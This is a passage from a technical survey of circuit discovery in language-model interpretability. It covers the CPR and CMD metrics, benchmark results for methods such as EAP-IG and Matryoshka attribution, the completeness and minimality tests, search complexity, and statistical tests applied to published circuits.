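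Two numbers summarise the resulting curve. With $f(C_k)$ as the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

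The two measures can disagree because some components reduce performance on the task. Suppose methods A and B both produce circuits that score 0 with up to 10% of the edges. Above that size, method A ranks helpful edges first, so its circuits score 2 until they contain half the edges, and 1 after that. Method B mixes in harmful edges as the full model does, so its circuits score 1 at every size above 10%.

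| | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Method B | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 |

Method A is better for finding what drives the right answer, and method B is better for explaining what the model does. Mueller and colleagues built circuits accordingly, using the highest signed scores for CPR and the highest absolute scores for CMD. A method whose circuits matched the model's performance at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a CPR above 1 means that some circuits outperform the full model.

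The table gives selected results on the public test set. All its methods except the random ranking use corrupted prompts. Node attribution here averages gradients as EAP-IG does, and the learned mask is Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object: CMD / CPR | Qwen2.5 0.5B, indirect object: CMD / CPR | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
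| Random ranking | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Node attribution | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |

EAP-IG did best on average by both measures, but one measure alone isn't enough to compare methods. On the indirect-object task, for example, the learned mask nearly matched EAP-IG by CMD but had a much lower CPR, close to 1, because its training objective rewards matching the full model and penalises overshooting it.

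Exact edge patching scored best on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen it scored clearly worse than its own gradient approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which poorly predicts the effect of ablating thousands together. Interactions between edges can't fully explain the result, since the learned mask considers many edges at once and didn't score best either. Exact patching did even worse on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. An edge from that circuit ranked above an edge outside it only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a random ranking and 81% for a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations.

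Circuits found with mean ablation also did worse than circuits found with corrupted prompts. For EAP on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with corrupted prompts. This is the result to expect from Miller and colleagues' argument, because the benchmark tests every circuit with corrupted prompts.

#### Why node circuits score badly

Node attribution scored well below the edge methods on most tasks. The weighted edge count described earlier penalises nodes, especially at the smallest circuit sizes. In GPT-2 small, 0.1% of the edges is 32 edges, but the name mover head L9H9 alone counts as 76. Mueller and colleagues therefore scored single dimensions of each component's output instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. The results provide little evidence of how well a list of whole heads, like the published indirect object circuit, would compare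 with an edge circuit containing the same components.

Node attribution had the highest CPR on multiple-choice questions in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B it scored 1.87, while the best edge method scored 1.05. Its CMD there was again much worse, at 0.33 against 0.09.

### The 2025 shared task and later leaders

BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit submissions from three teams, covering eight methods.

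Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They started Edge Pruning from the EAP-IG scores to save training time. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, the entry reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG and 2.39 for exact edge patching on the same private test set.

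A team led by Yaniv Nikankin kept the EAP-IG scores but improved how edges are selected. Some edges help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so the team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the strongest positive edges and chose the rest by absolute score. It also replaced greedy construction with an optimisation program. The entry's CMD scores were especially good in some cases, such as 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen2.5. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, it did much worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

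The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored whole paths from the embedding to the logits. This method did very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02, CPR 2.24) but badly on the same task in Qwen2.5 (CMD 0.57, CPR 0.35).

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. The entries also covered different models and tasks, and nobody compared how much computation they needed. Small gaps between the entries and the older methods mean little, since the published tables seem to take the older methods' scores from the public test set.

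Several methods have since improved on particular parts of the benchmark. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and the second best on the other two. Zhang and Wang tested their second-order correction on six combinations of model and task and found substantial but uneven gains. The main exception was the indirect object task in Gemma 2 2B.

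A much larger jump came in September 2026 from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*. Their method learns one score $s_c$ for each component or edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size $k$ and sets the masks to

$$m_c = \sigma(s_c + b_k)$$

where the constant $b_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. The method then runs the model with the masks in place and adjusts the scores to improve the output. The same scores have to work at every size, so one training run produces a full ranking, and no size penalty is necessary. The edge version took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

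A CPR of 5.6 is strange for a test of whether circuits reproduce a model, since a perfect reproduction scores 1. The method trains its scores to make the logit difference as large as possible, which encourages it to leave out anything that lowers that difference. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so scores above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide low scores at others. They also note that it gives little weight to small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and a ranking whose circuits score 0 up to that point and then rise to 1 still gets a CPR of 0.25, about the same as random rankings. Their alternative measure, compactness, counts how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, and averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale. The Matryoshka method also did well on this measure, though gradient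 methods sometimes beat it slightly.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the overshoot. They compared node-level Matryoshka circuits with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve was 1.0 for Matryoshka and 9.1 for JuntaLearner, where 12 would be perfect, so the average CMDs were about 0.92 and 0.24. Random edge rankings scored around 0.73 in the original benchmark, so the Matryoshka circuits are worse than random by this measure. They were trained for a different goal, and a loss that penalised overshooting would probably improve them.

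Changing the summary score can also change which of two curves looks better. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B, very small circuits built from one ranking recovered the behaviour, while circuits built from another scored nothing until they included about 1% of the heads, and then their faithfulness rose above 1. CPR and CMD were both better for the second ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed a score that caps faithfulness at 1 and spaces circuit sizes logarithmically. The first ranking did better on this score, by 0.76 to 0.59. Matryoshka circuits were also more faithful than JuntaLearner's on the benchmark by this score, because they recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. A single leaderboard position is therefore weak evidence that a method finds better circuits. Reporting CPR, CMD and the curve together shows much more clearly how methods compare.

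### What a faithful circuit can leave out

A circuit can score exactly 1 and still respond differently from the full model when one of its components is ablated. In the invented model from the discussion of search methods, where the output is $\max(5a, 6b) + 3c + 2d$, the full model scores 11, and so does the circuit of B, C and D. The circuit's faithfulness is 1, although it omits A, which can replace most of B's contribution. If an analyst then ablates B, the full model falls only to 10, while the circuit falls to 5. The faithfulness test can't detect this difference because it ablates A while B is intact.

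Real models give similar results. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used two attribution methods to search for the circuits that two models use to grade text, and kept the top 200 edges from each method. On average, 42% of the edges found by either method were found by both, so the methods agreed on roughly 118 of their 200 edges. This is far above chance, and the study describes the remaining disagreement as consistent with redundancy, where several small circuits can produce the same judgments. Errors in the attribution scores could also explain some of it.

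Choosing between two circuits by faithfulness alone can also lead an analyst to discard the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same search method. In one set of comparisons, the circuit with the better KL divergence score had worse held-out performance in 13% of pairs from a learned mask, 16% from EAP, 21% from ACDC and 24% from EAP-IG.

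The components that can produce a behaviour may also differ from those whose removal would stop it. Matryoshka trains its scores by corrupting everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner searches for groups of heads that do the most damage when corrupted together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on fifteen combinations of model and task, using one JuntaLearner configuration per model. Matryoshka's circuits were more faithful in eight combinations, but corrupting JuntaLearner's circuits harmed task performance more in twelve.

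## Testing whether anything is missing or superfluous

A perfectly faithful circuit may contain only half of a mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the right answer. Head a1 sends a signal to head a2, and head b1 sends the same signal to head b2. The logit difference is 3 if at least one route is intact and 0 if neither is. A circuit of a1 and a2 scores 3, the same as the full model. But ablating those two heads in the full model leaves the logit difference at 3, because the other route still works.

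Wang and colleagues used two such routes, joined by an OR operation, to explain why a circuit also needs a test of completeness. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, let $M$ be the full model, and let $K$ be any subset of the circuit's nodes. The incompleteness score for $K$ is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $C \setminus K$ means $C$ without $K$. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every $K$, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to any removal. An empty $K$ removes nothing, and the score is then the faithfulness gap. For the circuit of a1 and a2, the scores are:

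| $K$ | Circuit without $K$ | Model without $K$ | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| a1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a1 and a2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A circuit of all four heads scores 0 for each of its 16 subsets, because nothing outside it contributes to the answer. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules. They expect redundancy to be more common when an analyst studies one narrow task, since two mechanisms that behave differently on other text may do the same job on that task.

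### Searching for the worst removal

The indirect object circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random, with every subset equally likely.
- They removed whole groups, such as all the name movers.
- They built ten subsets greedily, choosing one node at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

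The random subsets and the whole groups gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but that is a different measure.) These subsets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues left them for future work.

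Random sampling can miss such cases. Suppose a gap appears only if $K$ contains three particular heads and leaves five others in place. A random subset meets this condition with probability 1/256, so ten draws would miss it about 96% of the time. The greedy search finds large gaps but not necessarily the largest, so 3.09 is a lower bound on the worst case. The circuit is incomplete by the criterion as Wang and colleagues state it.

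For comparison, they tested a simpler circuit with only 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. It has no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the full 26-head circuit, so a test of faithfulness alone would favour it. After many of the random and group removals, however, the full model still does the task much better than the simpler circuit does. Under the greedy search, the two circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores. The 13 extra heads therefore make the circuit respond more like the model to random and group removals, but not to the worst removals found by the search.

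An analyst can't tell from a high incompleteness score what to change. Niels and Iván show this with the earlier toy model, in which node A does the task alone and two other nodes always output −1 and +1. The circuit made of A and the +1 node gives the wrong answer, so it fails even with an empty $K$. Deleting the +1 node makes it complete. A circuit can therefore fail a test of completeness because it contains too much. Niels and Iván also object that the test only removes nodes from the circuit, although the obvious way to find a missing part is to add something and see whether the circuit improves.

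All of these removals use the same 15 sentence templates, but Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a failure on new prompts. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. This lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the failure.

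The prediction was correct, but the circuit only partly explains the result. On the confusing prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which they never do on the original prompts. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Removing the circuit from the model

Testing many subsets takes many runs, so later studies often ablate the whole circuit once, leave the rest of the model running, and check whether the model fails at the task. Chen and colleagues measure how far the output of $M \setminus C$ is from that of $M$, and a larger distance means a more complete circuit. We call this ablation the removal test and Wang and colleagues' criterion the subset test.

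Chen and colleagues prefer the removal test because the incompleteness score is unstable when estimated from a small sample of subsets. They ran each search method with five random seeds and estimated the incompleteness score from random subsets of two to five nodes. For ACDC, the score averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6 over five subsets, and 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 over 30 subsets. ACDC's removal score was 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Chen and colleagues' own combined search, which uses noising and denoising together, did better than the standard methods on both tests. Its incompleteness score over 30 subsets was 0.3, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for the standard methods, and its removal score was 1.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.4.

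The removal test has lower variance largely because it always makes the same removal, so the lower variance doesn't make it more valid. An average over random subsets is also a much weaker check than the original criterion, which requires a small score for every subset.

The removal test is closely related to one case of the subset test. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$$

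which compares the fully ablated model with the model that has lost only the circuit. If the two match, and the fully ablated model can't do the task, then removing the circuit also destroys the behaviour. A circuit that passes the subset test for every $K$ will therefore pass the removal test, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The gates from earlier show where the tests give different results. In each row, the model uses A and B, its intact output is 1, and the proposed circuit contains only A.

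| Model | Output of A alone | Output after removing A | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½A + ½B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the OR gate, both tests show that something is missing. For the AND gate, removing A destroys the behaviour, so the circuit passes the removal test, but it fails the subset test because A can't produce the answer without B.

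An analyst could catch the AND case by requiring faithfulness as well, but the two checks together can still miss a backup. Let A be a name mover, D its backup, and B an S-inhibition head that both of them need:

$$Y = (A \text{ OR } D) \text{ AND } B$$

The circuit of A and B outputs 1, like the full model, so it is faithful. Removing both heads leaves D without the signal it needs, so the output falls to 0 and the circuit passes the removal test. Only removing A alone reveals D, because the circuit then fails while the full model still works. The 13-head indirect object circuit might also pass the removal test despite leaving out backup heads. It includes the S-inhibition heads, so removing the whole circuit would probably disable those backups too.

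A circuit can also score better on the removal test because removing it does damage beyond the loss of the behaviour. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues described earlier, corrupting the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.07 more than corrupting all 144 heads. This extra fall improves the circuit's result on the removal test but appears as a gap of 1.07 on the subset test.

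### The smallest faithful and smallest complete sets

Chen and colleagues used their gates to work out which edges each test requires. The smallest set with the best faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest set with the best removal score contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate.

In a small example, the output is the sum of an AND gate and an OR gate:

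$$Y = (A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) + (A_3 \text{ OR } A_4)$$

The intact model's output is 2.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| all four | 2 | 0 |

The circuit in the first row is as small as a faithful circuit can be, but $A_4$ can replace $A_3$ when the circuit is removed. Removing the circuit in the second row destroys the behaviour, but that circuit can't reproduce it alone. The full set is the only one that can reproduce the behaviour alone and whose removal destroys it. Chen and colleagues think this explains why most automatic searches use noising, which fully recovers AND and ADDER gates and so balances faithfulness and size well.

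The result assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, as Chen and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper. When one gate feeds another, cutting far fewer edges can destroy the behaviour. In their example, an AND gate and an OR gate feed into a third node, which adds the two signals and passes the sum to the output. They show five of the six edges as the smallest complete set, but cutting only the two edges into the third node removes the whole signal.

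As an extreme case, corrupting all 157 edges into the logits of GPT-2 small produces exactly the model's output for the corrupted prompt. These edges are about 0.5% of the graph's edges, but as a circuit they would get as good a removal score as the whole model. Listing them doesn't explain how the model chooses a name, so a good removal score is informative only for a circuit that is also faithful.

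The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits of fixed sizes on the indirect object task, removed each circuit, and measured the accuracy of the rest of the model. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Edges removed | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 40% | 34% | 33% |
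| ACDC | 5,000 | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| EAP | 100 | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| EAP | 1,000 | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| EAP | 5,000 | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 76% | 67% | 66% |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 32% | 27% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 21% | 11% | 11% |

The difference between noising and the combined search is largest for EAP at most sizes. The theory predicts this because EAP with noising finds no edges of an OR gate, while the other two methods usually find one. Denoising alone does nearly as well as the combined search, as expected if completeness depends mainly on OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to weaknesses of the searches. For example, a greedy search with denoising may miss an OR gate that feeds an AND gate.

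### Minimality

A complete circuit may contain parts that the task doesn't need. The full model always passes the subset test, for instance, because comparing it with itself gives a score of 0 for every $K$. Wang and colleagues therefore also require minimality. For a node $v$ in the circuit and a subset $K$ of the other nodes, the minimality score is

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

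The score of a node $v$ is the effect of removing it after a set of other nodes $K$ has been removed. A circuit is minimal if every node has a high score for at least one $K$.

Redundant parts can qualify because we can choose $K$. In the four-head circuit with two routes, removing a1 alone leaves the logit difference at 3, so its score with an empty $K$ is 0. If $K$ contains b1 and b2, removing a1 lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so its score is 3.

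Completeness has to hold for every $K$, while minimality needs only one suitable $K$ per node. A search can therefore prove that a head belongs in the circuit by finding one $K$ such that the head matters once $K$ is removed. A search can also prove that the circuit is incomplete by finding a $K$ with a large gap, but not finding one doesn't prove that the circuit is complete.

Wang and colleagues got a reasonable score for most of the 26 heads by taking the head's own group as $K$, but some heads needed a more careful choice of $K$. Every head then scored at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, or about 0.04. The backup name movers scored lowest, and choosing a somewhat different set of backups hardly changed the circuit's behaviour.

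A minimum of 1% is low, given that the analyst may choose $K$ from about 34 million subsets of the other 25 heads. The result supports the claim that no head in the circuit is completely irrelevant, but some contribute very little. The result would be stronger if heads outside the circuit failed the same test.

### How a finer division can make a circuit minimal

Niels and Iván's toy model shows that dividing a model more finely can hide superfluous parts, even though it should reveal more of them because the analyst can remove smaller pieces.

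The full model is not minimal if the analyst treats the two constant nodes as one, because removing that combined node never affects the answer. If the analyst treats them separately, zero-ablating either one makes the answer wrong, as does ablating A. Every node then has a high minimality score, so the full model counts as minimal as well as faithful and complete, even though A alone also passes all three tests.

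This happens because the test removes one node $v$ at a time and compares the results before and after. It never treats the two constant nodes as a group. Niels and Iván recommend testing every subset of nodes instead:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup V)) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Here $V$ is a group of nodes and $K$ is a subset of the remaining nodes. If $V$ contains the nodes −1 and +1, the score is 0 whether or not A is present, so the test correctly identifies the pair as superfluous. But a 26-head circuit has about 2.5 trillion combinations of $V$ and $K$.

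A finer division can also, as expected, make a minimal circuit non-minimal. Niels and Iván add a node that sums −1 and +1 before the result reaches the output. Removing this node removes both constants at once and does not change the output, so the circuit is no longer minimal.

Mean ablation would solve the problem in this model, since the average output of the −1 node is −1. It wouldn't help with two nodes whose opposite outputs vary from prompt to prompt. Removing either one alone would change the answer, but removing both would not. Name movers and negative name movers partly cancel in this way, but the name movers are stronger, so the two groups together are not superfluous.

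### How hard the search is

Finding a smallest circuit is difficult in principle as well as slow in practice. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

Suppose a model gives the right answer only if it completes six subtasks. Component A can do subtasks 1 to 4, B can do 1, 3 and 5, and C can do 2, 4 and 6. B and C together cover all six, so they form the smallest faithful circuit. A search that always adds the component covering the most new subtasks starts with A, then adds B for subtask 5 and C for subtask 6, and returns all three.

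Finding the smallest faithful circuit is at least as hard as set cover, an NP-hard problem, because a transformer can implement the AND and OR operations that set cover involves. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of components.

Finding the smallest set of components whose removal destroys a behaviour is equally hard. If a model has several routes to the answer, the set must include at least one component from each route. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem, which is equivalent to set cover.

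Chen and colleagues argue more simply that the search is an NP problem because testing every combination of $N$ components takes about $2^N$ runs, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved it. The count alone doesn't prove it, because a method faster than exhaustive search might exist.

These results concern the worst case, and real models may be much easier to search. But they mean that no practical method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every model, so failing to find a smaller one is weak evidence that none exists.

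### A circuit for in-context learning

The indirect object study used a small model and a narrow sentence pattern. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the three criteria to larger models and a task that involves many more heads. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In this task, the prompt contains sentences of two classes, such as complaints and compliments, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". The model has to label a new sentence at the end.

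The study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao's account of the mechanism has these main steps:

- About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers copy each example sentence's class into the residual stream at its label.
- Two heads work out the class of the new sentence.
- About 90 "reader" heads attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose class matches, and copy those labels.
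- "Copier" heads in the last six layers turn the result into logits.
- About 24 "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Other heads detect whether any label has appeared twice and pass this signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the heads that read the labels attend to them. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late MLP blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the end of the prompt. Because all earlier positions ran normally, the test shows how well the named heads read the stored labels, but not whether those heads alone can store the labels.

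#### A replacement value that could not rank the heads

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. In the intact model, the margin averaged 0.55 for labels such as "foo" and "bar" and about 1.13 for rarer invented words such as "zorp" and "quil".

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, so the test replaced more than a thousand of them. When the test kept the named heads and replaced the others with their average outputs on natural text, the margin fell to −0.88 for ordinary invented labels and −0.79 for rare ones. Keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.79 and −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.81 and −0.82. These low margins don't show that the circuit failed, because the test couldn't distinguish the named heads from any others.

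Gao and Gao attribute this result to these averages being too far from the heads' normal outputs on the task, 2.5 times as far as averages over the task's own prompts. With a thousand such changes, the residual stream reached a state that the late layers had never received as input. Averages over matched prompts did distinguish the sets.

Matching also has to include the labels. Gao and Gao's prompts appear several times in a row with different labels. The first version of their test took the replacement activations from the next prompt, which was often the same text with another pair of labels. This error made one circuit's margin appear 0.49 higher than the intact model's, when the corrected margin was 0.28 lower.

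#### From 67 heads to 189

To find missing heads, Gao and Gao ablated each head in layers 0 to 27 separately and added 12 to the circuit. They later added 110 more from a search on prompts with meaningful labels. The table shows how much the margin changed from its intact value when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with those from matched prompts.

| Heads kept | Labels like "foo" | Labels like "zorp" |
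|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| No heads | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Random set of 189 | −0.64 | −0.98 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the intact margin. The table implies 49% for the first kind of label and 59% for the second. With matched averages, the figures are 60% and 77%.

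The 189-head circuit's margins are about 2.6 and 2.1 times those of the intact model, because the circuit leaves out many heads that work against the right answer. Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that removing the remaining heads there no longer hurts performance. They also show that the named groups have similar effects on new prompts. Neither check is the subset test. With an empty $K$, the incompleteness score is already 0.89, larger than the intact margin of 0.55, so the circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' criterion.

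The same 189 heads do very well in the removal test. Gao and Gao tested them in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, which has the same architecture. Removing them lowered the two margins by 0.61 and 1.00, almost exactly as much as removing every head (0.60 and 1.00). Yet these heads alone again produced larger margins than the intact model, by 0.43 and 1.29. This suggests that the circuit contains nearly all the heads that support the right label but leaves out some that reduce its margin.

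#### Populations in place of a minimal set

No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. The largest drop in the margin from ablating one head in Qwen3-4B is 0.14, for one of the two heads that compute the new sentence's class. Ablating the most important reader lowers the margin by only 0.09. By comparison, replacing the new sentence with one of the other class moves the margin by 1.33.

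Ablating the heads together had a much larger effect than ablating them one at a time. Ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The difference between single and joint ablation was even greater in Llama 3.2 3B, where no head in the layers tested changed the margin by more than 0.12, but ablating the top 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90.

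Gao and Gao attribute the large number of heads to the limited strength of each one. No head contributes more than 0.2 directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). In practice, 14 heads account for half of the change between the two classes, and 46 account for 80%. They therefore report populations of heads instead of a minimal set. They describe each population by the direction it reads or writes in the residual stream, and compare the results with those for random heads and random directions.

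Limited strength is only part of the explanation, since amplifying a few readers doesn't fully make up for the loss of the others. Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 for rare labels and 0.50 for other labels. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced the losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying them by eight made the results worse. The 17 readers must therefore carry information that the other three lack.

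A population can still be minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense. Their criterion asks whether a head matters once some set of other heads has been removed, and Gao and Gao did not run that test. With the same 1% floor, a reader would pass if it changed the margin of 0.55 by about 0.0055, so many of the 90 readers might pass. The evidence shows that the circuit isn't small and that no reader is indispensable in the intact model, but leaves open whether any reader is superfluous.

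The set of necessary heads also depends on the labels. Gao and Gao tested prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", both in their natural roles and swapped. Averaging the two margins measures how much the answer follows the examples rather than the meaning of the words. This average was 2.86 in the intact Qwen3-4B. With only the heads identified before the search on meaningful labels, it fell by 2.16, or about three quarters. Adding the 110 heads from that search reduced the loss to 0.16. Most of these heads had barely mattered for invented labels, probably because many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one.

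## Checking that a circuit is repeatable and better than chance

Gao and Gao compared their groups of heads with random heads from the same layers. Without such a comparison, a faithfulness score or a loss after ablation is hard to interpret, because some models lose a behaviour when almost any 30 heads are removed, and a large random circuit may preserve much of the behaviour. Even a circuit that outperforms random controls may depend on the prompts and settings used to find it, and other circuits may perform equally well.

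### Six circuits and five tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two come from models compiled with Tracr, where the true circuit is known in advance. The others are the indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and a circuit that completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model.

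The equivalence test compares the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$ prompt by prompt. If the two perform alike, each should outscore the other about half the time. With $s$ as the task score, a circuit passes unless the data contradict

$$\Big|\,P\big(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big| < 0.1$$

The indirect object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed. The test depends only on how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 above the model on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest would pass.

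The independence test checks what the model can still do without the circuit. If the circuit fully accounted for the model's performance, the scores of the model without it should be unrelated to the intact model's scores on the same prompts. The researchers measured the dependence between the two lists of scores, then repeatedly shuffled one list to see how much dependence arises by chance. Among the four circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed (p = 0.669). Passing means the test detected no relationship, and the study didn't measure how often the test would miss one.

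The minimality test needs a standard for how little an irrelevant edge matters:

1. Add a random path from the embedding to the logits to the circuit.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record the average absolute change in the score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get the range of changes that irrelevant edges cause.
4. Remove each of the circuit's own edges in turn, and call an edge unnecessary if its effect fails to exceed 90% of the changes from step 3, allowing for chance and for the number of edges tested.

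The induction circuit passed, while the indirect object and greater-than circuits failed. The study's main results list the docstring circuit as passing, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones. The researchers could delete about 50% of the greater-than circuit and 20% of the indirect object circuit, starting with the weakest edges, with little loss of faithfulness.

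This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which lets the analyst remove other components before testing a head. Here the rest of the circuit stays intact, so some edges that fail may be backups.

The two remaining tests are easier to pass because they compare the circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. The researchers built 100 random circuits at each size by adding random paths from the embedding to the logits. A circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of the 100, the number needed to show that it beats more than 90% of all such circuits.

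The sufficiency test compares each circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large will usually lack a necessary edge. For example, if a circuit has 50 necessary edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the random circuit will include all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

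The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. The table gives results for random edges drawn from outside the circuit and for random edges drawn from the whole model.

| Test | Tracr models | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
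| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |
| Necessity, against edges outside the circuit | | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Necessity, against edges from the whole model | | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The published circuits are clearly better than random circuits, but none consists of exactly the components relevant to its task. The induction circuit, from a very small model, comes closest.

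### Matching the control to the circuit

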